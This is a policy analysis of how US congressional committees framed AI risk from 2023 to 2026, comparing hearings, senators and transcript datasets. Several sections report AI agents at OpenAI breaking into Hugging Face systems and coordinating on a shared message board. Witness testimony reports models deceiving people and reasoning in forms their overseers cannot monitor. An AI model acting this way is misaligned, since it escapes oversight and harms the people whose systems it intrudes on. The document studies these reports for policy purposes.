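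Leach's description of the witnesses is also uncertain. Leach writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and elsewhere that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. But in the paper's list of 21 names, eight are labeled as industry alone and three others have a mixed label that includes industry. Leach also reads Blumenthal's remark about a pause as unwillingness to slow AI down. But the remark was a prediction, and Blumenthal was working on a legislative framework for AI at the time, so it is weak evidence that he opposed firm regulation.

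Frontier risk did come up in those hearings. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. Leach, however, argues that promises about the future pushed aside harms already under way, such as automated scams against older people and the environmental damage from data centers.

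In 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers, the House Judiciary Committee described AI mainly as an industry that governments might overregulate. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records an April 2 hearing of the antitrust subcommittee. Three of the four witnesses came from policy organizations, and the fourth, Alvaro Bedoya, was a former FTC commissioner. The chair, Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin, denied that a few firms dominated AI: "This isn't a monopoly story. It's a success story." He warned that regulators would freeze the market in favor of established companies.

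Jerrold Nadler of New York, the ranking member, thought a few entrenched companies already controlled AI, and wanted a strong FTC to enforce antitrust and consumer law against them. The two men agreed that the problem was competition but disagreed about almost everything else. Neither discussed loss of control or biological weapons in his opening statement, though Nadler put into the record a news article in which Elon Musk called AI one of the biggest risks to civilization.

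On September 18, 2025, another House Judiciary subcommittee considered whether Congress should preempt, or override, state AI laws. The hearing was titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" (House Judiciary Committee, 2025). The witnesses were two legal scholars and two think tank fellows, with none from an AI company or federal agency.

The chair, Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said state legislatures were considering around a thousand AI bills and would create "a patchwork of indecision by the AI industry". He warned that the delay would let China catch up, and he blamed state lawmakers, above all those in California. Adam Thierer, a think tank fellow, wanted Congress to start by preempting state rules on frontier models. He argued that these rules cost the rest of the country more than they benefited any state, and that state officials lacked the technical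 expertise and national security information to write them.

Hank Johnson of Georgia, the ranking member, was more concerned about people whom AI products had injured, especially children. Several bereaved parents attended, including Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a chatbot made by Character Technologies. Garcia and other parents were suing under state law, including common law, the judge-made rules on matters such as negligence. Johnson warned that a broad federal law could end those cases. He said the Supreme Court had interpreted references to state "requirements" in federal statutes as including common-law duties, so Congress would have to protect such lawsuits explicitly.

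At the end of the hearing, Issa put the opposite view to the witnesses, that the common law survives unless Congress expressly overrides it, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas agreed. Nobody at the hearing resolved the disagreement, which would matter a great deal to families with pending lawsuits. Neil Richards of Washington University called broad preemption reckless but did not object to all preemption. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked him how a company could train one model if one state required tests in 27 areas and another in 35. Richards conceded that it would be very challenging and said he would welcome a sensible federal law.

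Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the full committee, defended differences between state laws by saying, "I am a quilt person, I like patchworks". Members of both parties gave different answers to mostly the same question of which government's law should apply and who should be able to sue, as one would expect if jurisdiction were shaping the discussion. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote that summer against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws also influenced the discussion.

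Frontier risk came up twice. Frazier said that AI had made it easier for bad actors to create biological weapons. He used this danger, which might have supported strict rules, to argue that only the federal government, not the states, should regulate the training of frontier models.

Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, complained that Congress's discussions of AI had been "really oriented on the aspects of the issue that are familiar". He described a widely shared view that AI able to improve itself might reach "escape velocity", and said the country had only one chance to get this right. He suggested more federal support for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The next speaker, Deborah Ross of North Carolina, moved on to copyright and child safety.

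### Armed Services: falling behind China

The Armed Services committees have heard more about catastrophic AI risk than House Judiciary, though their members have mostly responded by asking how the Pentagon can adopt AI faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications* (2023) is the transcript of an April 2023 hearing on improving Defense Department operations. Joe Manchin of West Virginia chaired the hearing, which the cybersecurity subcommittee held. The witnesses were Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, a nonprofit research organization that does a great deal of work for the Pentagon, and executives from Palantir, a data company, and Shift5, a firm working on the security of weapons systems.

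Matheny described the dangers most directly, saying that AI models could help people develop cyber and biological weapons, and that the most likely route was for a rival to steal the models from the United States or build them with American chips. Many of his remedies used the Pentagon's own powers. For example, he wanted its contracts with cloud providers to require identity checks on customers before they trained large models. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, although the Senate Banking Committee has jurisdiction over that law. When Manchin asked what Congress should learn from its slowness over the internet, Matheny said, "I think we need a licensing regime". Manchin ended his questions by asking all three witnesses to send ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days.

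The ranking member, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, brought up the open letter calling for a pause. He thought the greater risk was "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". All three witnesses agreed that a pause was impractical. Matheny said it would be close to impossible to verify one internationally, though he thought the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to secure their models against theft.

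Shyam Sankar of Palantir wanted at least 5 percent of the defense budget to go to capabilities that "will terrify our adversaries". Josh Lospinoso of Shift5 said most major weapons systems could not yet run AI because their data was hard to extract. Both held China partly responsible, along with the Pentagon, which they said bought new technology too slowly. Companies that sell to the military have an interest in that diagnosis, though it may still be right.

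Rounds was chairing the same subcommittee by March 25, 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) shows that only he and the ranking member, Jacky Rosen of Nevada, attended the open session. Officials from Cyber Command and two other Pentagon bodies had already briefed members in a closed session. The public witnesses were Jim Mitre, another RAND researcher, and executives from the AI companies Scale AI and Cohere.

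Mitre spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or exceeds humans across a wide range of mental tasks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers from the top 1 percent. He said AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that left the victim unable to retaliate. He said it could also shift the balance of power between countries, teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, act as an independent agent outside human control, and start an unstable arms race. To illustrate loss of control, he described AI able to "break out of the box" and operate across cyberspace. About 16 months later, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had done something similar at Hugging Face.

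Rounds began his first question by saying, "We can't slow down on the development of AI", but he also acknowledged the dangers. Mitre answered that the government should follow the technology closely, look for military uses, and prepare for contingencies, including loss of control. Rounds then asked Scale AI's Dan Tadross about unused military data and "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would do much of a command staff's routine work. The rest of the hearing covered benchmarks, human control of weapons, energy, purchasing rules and the workforce. No senator asked specifically about AI escaping human control, but Mitre raised it again when he suggested that military systems might need kill switches.

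Rosen was more concerned than Rounds with setting limits on AI. She said the country was operating "without guardrails" and asked each witness how to write rules without stifling innovation. Mitre favored testing what models could do but left decisions about regulation to the government. Tadross warned that models often do well on public tests because they have seen the questions in training, and recommended private tests designed for military uses. David Ferris of Cohere wanted to let contracting officers buy more AI without a competition, which at the time they could do only for purchases below $250,000.

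RAND witnesses raised frontier risk with the subcommittee in both years, but senators spent most of their questions on competing with China. The closed sessions may have been different. A later defense proposal, the October 2026 Senate bill that Vincent reported on, also deals directly with powerful models. It would combine reporting requirements for large AI contractors with voluntary guidance.

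### Commerce: networks, regulators and the race with China

The 2023 Commerce hearing was about transparency. By May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee was mainly discussing whether regulation would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Its May 21 hearing, "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership", covered the growing number of state AI bills and whether the European Union's AI Act discriminated against American companies.

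The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI in the Everyday* (2025) covers a hearing two weeks later before the committee's communications subcommittee. Three of the four witnesses came from business, representing a telecommunications trade association, Nvidia, and the wireless AI company DeepSig. The fourth directed AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research center. This fits the larger share of business witnesses that Ban and colleagues found at Energy and Commerce.

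Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the full committee, said its jurisdiction covered "almost every layer of the AI tech stack", from electricity and fiber-optic cable to data and consumer products. His examples of AI's uses included software that blocks robocalls, one of his constituents' most frequent complaints, and the singer Randy Travis's use of AI to recreate his voice after a stroke. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Hudson of North Carolina, said the internet had grown under light regulation and that AI should have the same chance. He cited China's DeepSeek model as evidence that the American lead was at risk.

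Doris Matsui of California, the ranking member, also wanted the country to lead. She blamed the Trump administration for holding it back through tariffs, cuts to research, and delays to a $42 billion program to extend broadband. She called the proposed moratorium on state AI laws "misguided and dangerous" because Congress had not put strong federal rules in place.

Matsui and Guthrie touched on cybersecurity in their opening statements, but neither they nor Hudson mentioned engineered pathogens or AI escaping human control. Guthrie did, however, use the word "existential" for both the opportunities and the risks when he recalled an earlier full committee hearing. Interest in cables and spectrum is unsurprising from a communications subcommittee, and the hearing took place more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in. After the break-in, Maria Cantwell raised pathogens and uranium enrichment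 at a Senate Commerce hearing on telecommunications networks. That subject was similarly narrow, so a dramatic event can evidently bring frontier risk into a Commerce hearing where it would otherwise not have come up.

### One witness before four House committees

Adam Thierer, the think tank fellow at the September Judiciary hearing, had already testified before three other House committees that year. His account of those appearances, published by his employer, the R Street Institute, shows how much the problem under discussion changed from one committee to the next.

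| Date in 2025 | Committee | Problem | Thierer's main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Science, Space, and Technology (subcommittee) | DeepSeek had narrowed the US lead over China | An eight-part agenda, including open-source AI, more energy, skilled immigration and limits on state rules |
| May 21 | Energy and Commerce (subcommittee) | European and state regulators were squeezing US companies | A moratorium on excessive AI regulation |
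| June 5 | Oversight and Government Reform | Federal agencies were slow to adopt AI | Modernize government systems and policies |
| September 18 | Judiciary (subcommittee) | State AI laws conflicted with one another | Preempt state rules on frontier models, then rules on algorithmic bias |

Thierer's advice changed less than the problems the committees discussed. He called for limits on state regulation in April, May and September, and in June he told the Oversight Committee that the government's own gains from AI depended partly on how it regulated AI more broadly. The same witness testified each time, over about five months of one Congress and under one House majority. The comparison suggests that a committee can strongly affect which problem gets discussed, while a prepared witness offers much the same solution to each.

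This evidence is limited because Thierer wrote the account of the first three hearings himself, and witnesses are expected to address the subject on their invitation. His summaries mention cybersecurity once, in passing, and never mention loss of control or biological misuse. A witness who worked on AI safety might still have raised those subjects at all four hearings, as Mitre did in the Senate.

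### Homeland Security: from buying AI to defending against it

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee oversees both domestic security and the running of the government. Peters's September 2023 hearing was about the running of the government. The harm discussed was that agencies might buy AI without understanding it, and the remedy was better purchasing rules. Blumenthal and Hawley, who are better known for their AI work on the Judiciary Committee, both attended.

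By 2026 the hearings focused mainly on security. In June, Andy Ogles's House subcommittee considered attacks on essential services and asked how well CISA was doing its job. On September 30, Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents in a Senate subcommittee that, as Kokotajlo notes, covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. It was an unlikely place to discuss superintelligence, but as chair Hawley could put the subject on the agenda.

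CBS News reported that the full Senate committee's incoming chair is preparing hearings that also start from terrorism, the danger that led Congress to create the Department of Homeland Security. Terrorism leads naturally to biological misuse, since an AI model that helps plan an attack might also help make the weapon.

Among these committee types, frontier risk has become most prominent in Homeland Security, and most of the change came after the Hugging Face break-in. The committee's rules did not change between 2023 and 2026, but the break-in gave its members a security incident to discuss that fell within their jurisdiction.

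### Intelligence: foreign governments and the agencies that watch them

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the official record of its September 2023 hearing. The title presents AI as both a help to intelligence agencies and a possible threat to national security. One witness was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds AI Hearing* (2023), reports that he urged governments to agree on common AI standards and saw advantages in the United States leading the effort. Before the hearing, Warner had written to the White House asking for more AI experts in the federal workforce. These proposals would help the government understand and influence AI but would put few direct limits on developers.

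At the House Intelligence Committee's July 2026 hearing on technology theft, the harm discussed was that a powerful model might end up in foreign hands. Blame was placed on a foreign spy service or the agencies that failed to stop it, and the AI company was presented mostly as a victim. Someone worried about losing control of AI would be more likely to see the company as the cause.

Two public hearings are a small sample, and the Intelligence committees' role in frontier AI may be growing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter asking Clayton and the White House science adviser for a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats. The Intelligence committees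 oversee Clayton's office, so they could reasonably ask him about both issues.

### What members raised when the remit was wide

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and policy experts (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). The subcommittee can investigate a wide range of subjects, and its members raised far more kinds of danger in one sitting than members did at the hearings above.

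James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to use AI to put a person's likeness into pornography. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might block US forces from using lethal force because it judged this immoral. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up AI in the war with Iran, as well as AI's energy use and effect on the climate.

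Many members were also uneasy about Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic had limited to selected customers because it could apparently break into major institutions. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race meant "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", but recommended serious federal funding for AI safety research. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and pictured a future in which "the house is on fire".

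The committee's broad remit may partly explain this range, but the format probably mattered too. A roundtable is less formal than a hearing and has no bill under discussion, so members may feel freer to speculate. The timing also differed, because Anthropic had only recently announced Mythos, and the 2025 hearings had no comparable news. And the account quotes the most striking lines, so it may leave out duller questions about agency purchasing. Members raised more fears than remedies. Burlison of Missouri, the Republican who opened the meeting, was more interested in how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

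### The five typical frames

The table below gives the most common frame for each committee type in the hearings described so far, though individual members often departed from it. The year also matters, because discussion of frontier risk was much easier to find in 2026 than in 2025. The Intelligence row rests on the least evidence.

| Committee type | Harm | Party held responsible | Remedy discussed | Frontier risk |
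|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | Injuries to children and other users; conflicting state laws; market concentration | AI companies, or state legislatures | Lawsuits, preemption, antitrust enforcement | Present in the Senate in 2023; in the House in 2025, raised by one member and one witness; missing from the antitrust hearing's opening statements |
| Armed Services | Losing a military lead to China | China, and slow Pentagon purchasing | Faster adoption, better data, conditions in contracts | Present in RAND testimony in 2023 and 2025, but senators asked little about loss of control |
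| Intelligence | Theft or hostile use of American AI | Foreign governments, and US agencies that fail to stop them | Common standards, more federal expertise, better protection from spies | Present mainly as the theft of advanced models; little public evidence on loss of control |
| Commerce | Losing economic leadership; products that are hard to understand | State and European regulators, or the Trump administration | Light regulation, disclosure, investment in networks | Missing from the June 2025 opening statements, apart from cyberattack; present in the Senate in July 2026 |
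| Homeland Security | Attacks on essential services; poor government purchases of AI | Attackers, federal agencies and, for Hawley, developers | Oversight of CISA, purchasing rules, liability | Prominent in 2026, including cyberattack and loss of control |

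## The same lawmaker in different committees

Each of the five typical frames is an average over the lawmakers who spoke in those committees. The averages could differ because a committee changes how its members describe AI (a venue effect), because the committees have different members (a composition effect), or both. If the venue effect is large, a reform that moves AI to a new committee could change how the same members describe it. If composition explains most of the difference, the choice of members would probably matter more than the new committee's jurisdiction.

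### How two committees can differ when no senator changes

Committee averages can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Senator A raises the possibility of catastrophe in 30 percent of speaking turns and Senator B in 10 percent, whatever the committee. Both sit on Judiciary and Armed Services, but A speaks mostly in Judiciary and B mostly in Armed Services. Their combined average is therefore higher in Judiciary, even though neither senator raises catastrophe more often there.

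| | Turns mentioning catastrophe in Judiciary | Turns mentioning catastrophe in Armed Services |
|---|---|---|
| Senator A | 12 of 40 (30%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Senator B | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Both senators | 13 of 50 (26%) | 7 of 50 (14%) |

Catastrophe comes up almost twice as often in Judiciary, but neither senator is more likely to mention it there when speaking. The whole 12-point gap comes from how often each of them speaks in each committee.

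Now suppose the committee does matter, and both senators raise catastrophe 10 percentage points more often in Judiciary than in Armed Services. A's rate is 40 percent of turns in Judiciary and 30 percent in Armed Services, and B's is 20 percent and 10 percent. Judiciary's total rises to 18 of 50 turns, or 36 percent, while Armed Services stays at 14 percent. Of the 22-point gap, 10 points are venue effect and 12 are composition effect. Someone who had only the committee totals could not separate the two.

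### A regression that compares members with themselves

Researchers can remove the composition effect with a regression that gives every member and every date a separate baseline:

Y = α(member) + δ(date) + β(committee) + ε

Y is 1 if a speaking turn mentions catastrophe and 0 otherwise. α is the member's usual rate, and δ is how much everyone's rate rises or falls in a particular week or month. β is the venue effect relative to a reference committee, and ε is everything else. If Armed Services is the reference and the news has no effect, the regression on the first version of the example gives an α of 0.30 for A and 0.10 for B, and a β of zero for Judiciary. On the second version, β for Judiciary is 0.10, the 10-point venue effect without the 12 points due to composition.

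The estimate of β depends on members who speak in more than one committee, because only their statements can show a change between committees. Estimating date effects also requires at least two committees to hold hearings in the same period. If Armed Services discussed AI only in March 2025 and Homeland Security only in September 2026, the regression could not separate the effect of the committee from the effect of the Hugging Face break-in.

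Other influences can still look like a venue effect in the regression, and the most serious is probably the choice of witnesses. A senator who mentions loss of control just after a RAND researcher brings it up may be reacting to the researcher rather than to the committee's jurisdiction. The chair chose the witness, perhaps because of that jurisdiction, so the witness's influence belongs in an estimate of the full effect of sending AI to that committee, but not in a test of whether senators think in terms of the laws their committee oversees.

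Hearing topics create a similar problem. A hearing about wireless networks will usually produce few remarks about pathogens, no matter who attends. Comparing only hearings on the same topic would remove part of the effect researchers are trying to measure, because committees choose topics that fit their jurisdiction.

Members also choose which hearings to attend. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Artificial Intelligence Applications to Operations in Cyberspace* (2022) lists seven senators as present, but only two of the same subcommittee's nine members came to its open session on AI in March 2025. If senators attend mainly when a hearing suits an argument they already want to make, the regression will attribute the effect of that choice to the committee. The regression also assumes that a member's usual rate is constant, which may not hold after the member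 gains or loses a chair.

Finally, turns within one hearing are not independent, because the speakers have heard the same witnesses on the same topic. A hundred turns from four hearings are in some ways closer to four observations than to a hundred. A 10-point difference would mean little without many hearings per committee.

### What the transcript datasets offer

*CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains records of 32,697 hearings from 86 committees between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for 32,435 of them. It uses standardized committee names, gives the subcommittee for 17,507 hearings, and lists the members who spoke at each hearing and how many times they spoke. Researchers could therefore use it to find lawmakers who spoke about a subject in more than one committee.

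For their own case study on energy, three of the researchers labeled 1,000 sentences from House Energy and Commerce hearings, each containing an energy-related word. They found that 133 supported fossil fuels, 183 discouraged their use, 393 were neutral and 291 were irrelevant. They then trained language models on these labels and used the models to score the committee's other hearings. The same approach might work for frontier risk, but it would probably need a much larger labeled sample because the subject comes up so rarely.

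The main difficulty for AI is timing. Committees do not have to publish transcripts, and Hiray and colleagues note that official ones can take months or years to appear. They had none from Energy and Commerce for 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic led to a preference for video records. Even a fairly prompt transcript can take several months. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on the White House's AI plan in September 2025, and the printed version, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), dates from the following February. CoCoHD also stops two and a half years before the Hugging Face break-in.

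In *C-QUERI*, Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025) split transcripts of 16,130 hearings held by 76 committees between 2003 and 2022 into about 3.3 million statements. They then trained a model to distinguish questions from answers. In samples they checked by hand, about 94 percent of the statements had the right boundaries, and the model had labeled questions and answers correctly about 87 percent of the time.

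They then tested whether a language model could tell a questioner's party from the question alone. The model was right 59 percent of the time with speakers' names removed and 92 percent with them left in. Always guessing the party that asked more questions would have been right 52 percent of the time. The model did no better than guessing at whether a questioner belonged to the majority or the minority.

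Rudra and colleagues conclude that partisan language is more distinctive in committees such as Oversight and Homeland Security than in Armed Services. That conclusion seems to rest on raw accuracy, which depends partly on how unevenly each committee's questions are split between the two parties. Subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the larger party changes the ranking.

| Committee | Model's accuracy (%) | Always guessing the larger party (%) | Gain (points) |
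|---|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | 64.48 | 54.75 | 9.73 |
| House Armed Services | 59.27 | 51.20 | 8.07 |
| House Judiciary | 62.54 | 55.19 | 7.35 |
| Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | 67.13 | 63.99 | 3.14 |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | 72.48 | 70.21 | 2.27 |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | 60.95 | 60.54 | 0.41 |

On this measure, questions in House Armed Services reveal party much more than questions in House Oversight. Improving on guesses is harder when guessing already works well, so the new ranking is not reliable either. Some of the gain could also come from the model learning what particular members like to ask about, if their questions appeared in both the training and test data. Party seems to have a fairly small effect on the wording of most questions. The committee could still affect wording, but these tests compare parties,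 not one member's questions in different committees. The dataset also ends before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so it is of little use for studying current AI debates.

No published study appears to have measured how the committee venue affects the way a lawmaker describes AI risk. The closest thing to a count of AI hearings is an analysis of 28 congressional hearings from 2023 by Chamber of Progress, an industry group. The group is funded by technology companies and lobbies on AI policy, so anyone using its categories should check them against the transcripts. Few members would have spoken about AI in several committees across only 28 hearings.

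### Rounds, Klobuchar and Cruz

Without such a study, the best available evidence is what individual senators said in different committees at about the same time. These few comparisons cannot replace a regression, and none of them holds the witnesses and the topic constant.

Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, is the closest match in date because he sat on both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees in 2025, and both met on March 25. That morning the Intelligence Committee held its annual hearing on worldwide threats. According to the transcript in Rev's *Leaked War Texts Hearing Day 1*, neither the chair nor the vice chair mentioned AI in his opening statement. The chair, Tom Cotton, began with China, Iran and drug cartels. The vice chair, Mark Warner, spent much of his statement on news that senior officials had discussed military plans in a group chat that included a journalist.

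At 3:31 that afternoon, Rounds opened the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing on AI. He cited the Chinese model DeepSeek and warned that without quick action "China will not be playing catch up. We will." He also raised how much control people should keep over weapons. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, he described drones in the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia that had identified and attacked targets with no human involved. He asked each witness to distinguish between a human making a decision, supervising it, and playing no part in it.

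The two hearings differed mainly because their subjects did. The Intelligence Committee focused mostly on a scandal that had broken the day before, so a low count of AI remarks there would be weak evidence that Rounds changes his view between committees. Within Armed Services he was consistent, since he had also opposed slowing down AI in 2023. He also raised safety elsewhere, in a letter he and Maria Cantwell sent to the White House about AI safety and cyber threats.

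Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was on both Judiciary and Commerce in 2023. When Sam Altman testified before a Judiciary subcommittee that May, she told him that ChatGPT had made up an address for a polling place in her state. She also asked about local news organizations whose work AI companies use. Her main Commerce proposal that year, a November bill with the South Dakota Republican John Thune, dealt with transparency reports and standards for high-risk AI. The change fits Commerce's usual treatment of AI as a product. But in September she had also introduced a bill with Josh Hawley against deceptive AI content about candidates and chaired a hearing on AI and elections in a third committee, Rules. Questions and bills are also different kinds of evidence, so the comparison suggests that the committee had at most a modest effect, mainly on the remedy.

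Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, also sat on both committees, but he is harder to use as a comparison because he chaired Commerce. On September 10, 2025, a Commerce subcommittee heard from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Tech Policy Press' *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (2025) describes Kratsios as willing to work with legislators on proposals including Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary relief from federal rules. Six days later, a Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children. Because Cruz could set the agenda at Commerce but not at Judiciary, a difference between his statements in the two would reflect both the committee and his role as chair.

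### The September 30, 2026 hearing

Hawley's September 2026 hearing on AI agents allows a different comparison, because at least eight senators heard the same five witnesses discuss the same break-in. If the committee strongly shaped what the senators said, their descriptions should have been fairly similar.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Rogue AI*, 2026). The five witnesses were Chris Painter of METR; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models; Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University; and Kurt Gaudette, an executive at Dragos, which protects industrial control systems from cyberattack.

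The day before, a nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face break-in, asking for an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The same day in Washington, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives, who signed safety commitments that Trump described as "morally binding".

Hawley treated AI agents as products. If a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, he argued, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call reported that this position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure whether AI would lead to human extinction but deeply concerned about cyberattacks. He also attacked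 AI companies for seeking an exemption from antitrust law. Hawley thus raised lawsuits and antitrust, both Judiciary Committee subjects, in a Homeland Security subcommittee.

Painter said about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. He described the attack on Hugging Face as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal the agents had been pursuing. Hobbhahn warned that models already deceive people while pursuing other goals. He wanted companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees throughout development, and to keep models' written reasoning readable by humans.

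Ohm thought existing law already offered some ways to hold companies accountable, such as negligence claims in state courts and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair practices. He doubted that criminal law would work well, because hacking offenses often require proof of a person's intent. He therefore recommended strict liability when an AI agent causes death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which means a company would pay for the damage even if nobody could prove it was careless. He also suggested letting victims sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law that the Judiciary committees handle.

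Gaudette's advice was the closest to the work of a homeland security committee. He described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which the attacker used an AI system that pointed them to the network controlling the utility's equipment and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette wanted Congress to update the laws on sharing information about cyberattacks and give utilities a clearer federal contact during an attack. Kokotajlo asked for broader measures, including disclosure of companies' incident logs and of how much computing power they devote to keeping AI under control.

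The senators responded to this testimony in different ways. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, repeatedly warned that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and said the United States had to remain competitive in AI. Joni Ernst wanted stronger safeguards but also talked about the benefits of AI for police and the military. She and Gary Peters both worried about the United States slowing down while China did not.

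Ashley Moody, also a Florida Republican, was concerned about fraud and harm to children. Her questions about transparency, information sharing and incident reporting came closest to remedies the committee could write itself. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the ranking member, said that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that many incidents might never become public. Richard Blumenthal urged support for his bill with Hawley, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

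Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, questioned the argument about China, doubting that a government that had severely restricted the internet would let AI agents "go crazy" in its own economy. He then asked Hobbhahn how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." According to Liu, Hobbhahn explained that researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and that they had no reliable way to monitor such reasoning.

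### Evidence against a strong venue effect

The eight senators agreed that the break-in was serious but differed on who was responsible and what to do. Hawley blamed developers and wanted lawsuits. Scott talked mainly about China, Kim about weak voluntary promises, and Moody about fraud. If the committee's jurisdiction had a strong effect, more of them would probably have focused on protecting hospitals and utilities and on whether CISA was doing its job. A witness, Gaudette, raised most of those points.

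Party explains some of the pattern, since the Democrats generally preferred mandatory rules and the Republicans were more worried about restraining American companies. It does not explain Hawley's position, or why Peters shared the Republicans' worry about China. Peters's membership of another committee may explain his worry. Four of the eight senators (Scott, Ernst, Peters and Blumenthal) are on the Senate Armed Services Committee's March 2025 roster. Three of those four argued that the United States must not fall behind China. None of the other four did, although Gallego brought up the argument to dispute it.

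Senators might pick up a concern with China in Armed Services and bring it to their other committees, or they might seek seats on Armed Services because they already have that concern. Blumenthal does not fit the pattern, and Gallego and Kim had both served on the House Armed Services Committee before becoming senators. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but a senator's party and other committees seem to have predicted what the senator said on September 30 better than the committee holding the hearing did.

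The hearing does not rule out a smaller venue effect. If being in Homeland Security made every senator talk about security 10 percentage points more often, the differences between them would be the same. That shift could be detected only by comparing their statements here with those they made in other committees.

### Hawley, Blumenthal and Scott in other committees

Hawley, Blumenthal and Scott were already on the full Homeland Security committee in 2023, according to its roster (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2023). All three have addressed AI in other committees.

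Hawley has consistently proposed letting people sue AI companies. At the Judiciary hearing with Altman in May 2023, he suggested that Congress do this because industry tends to capture the agencies that regulate it. In September 2025 he chaired the Judiciary hearing with the parents and again argued that victims should be able to sue. A year later he said much the same in Homeland Security, though the harm he emphasized had changed from children using chatbots to cyberattacks on hospitals and banks. He may favor lawsuits partly because of his years on Judiciary or his earlier career as Missouri's attorney general, but comparing these hearings cannot show which.

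Hawley's written inquiry to OpenAI, three weeks before the September 2026 hearing, had a somewhat different emphasis. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his questions. At the hearing he was less sure about extinction. The difference is small, and he may not have fully shared the warnings he cited.

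Blumenthal has also been consistent. In 2023, while he chaired the Judiciary subcommittee, he and Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most advanced models. The testing program he promoted in Homeland Security would put the Department of Energy in charge, but it too relies on the government to examine models before they cause harm. Two weeks before the hearing, he and Hawley asked Senate leaders for a vote on the testing bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At the hearing, Hawley concentrated on liability and Blumenthal on testing, even though both supported the bill.

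Armed Services adds little to the comparison. Blumenthal attended its 2022 hearing on AI in cyberspace, but that was before ChatGPT and more than four years before the Hugging Face break-in. Any difference from what he says now would probably have more to do with changes in the technology than with the committee.

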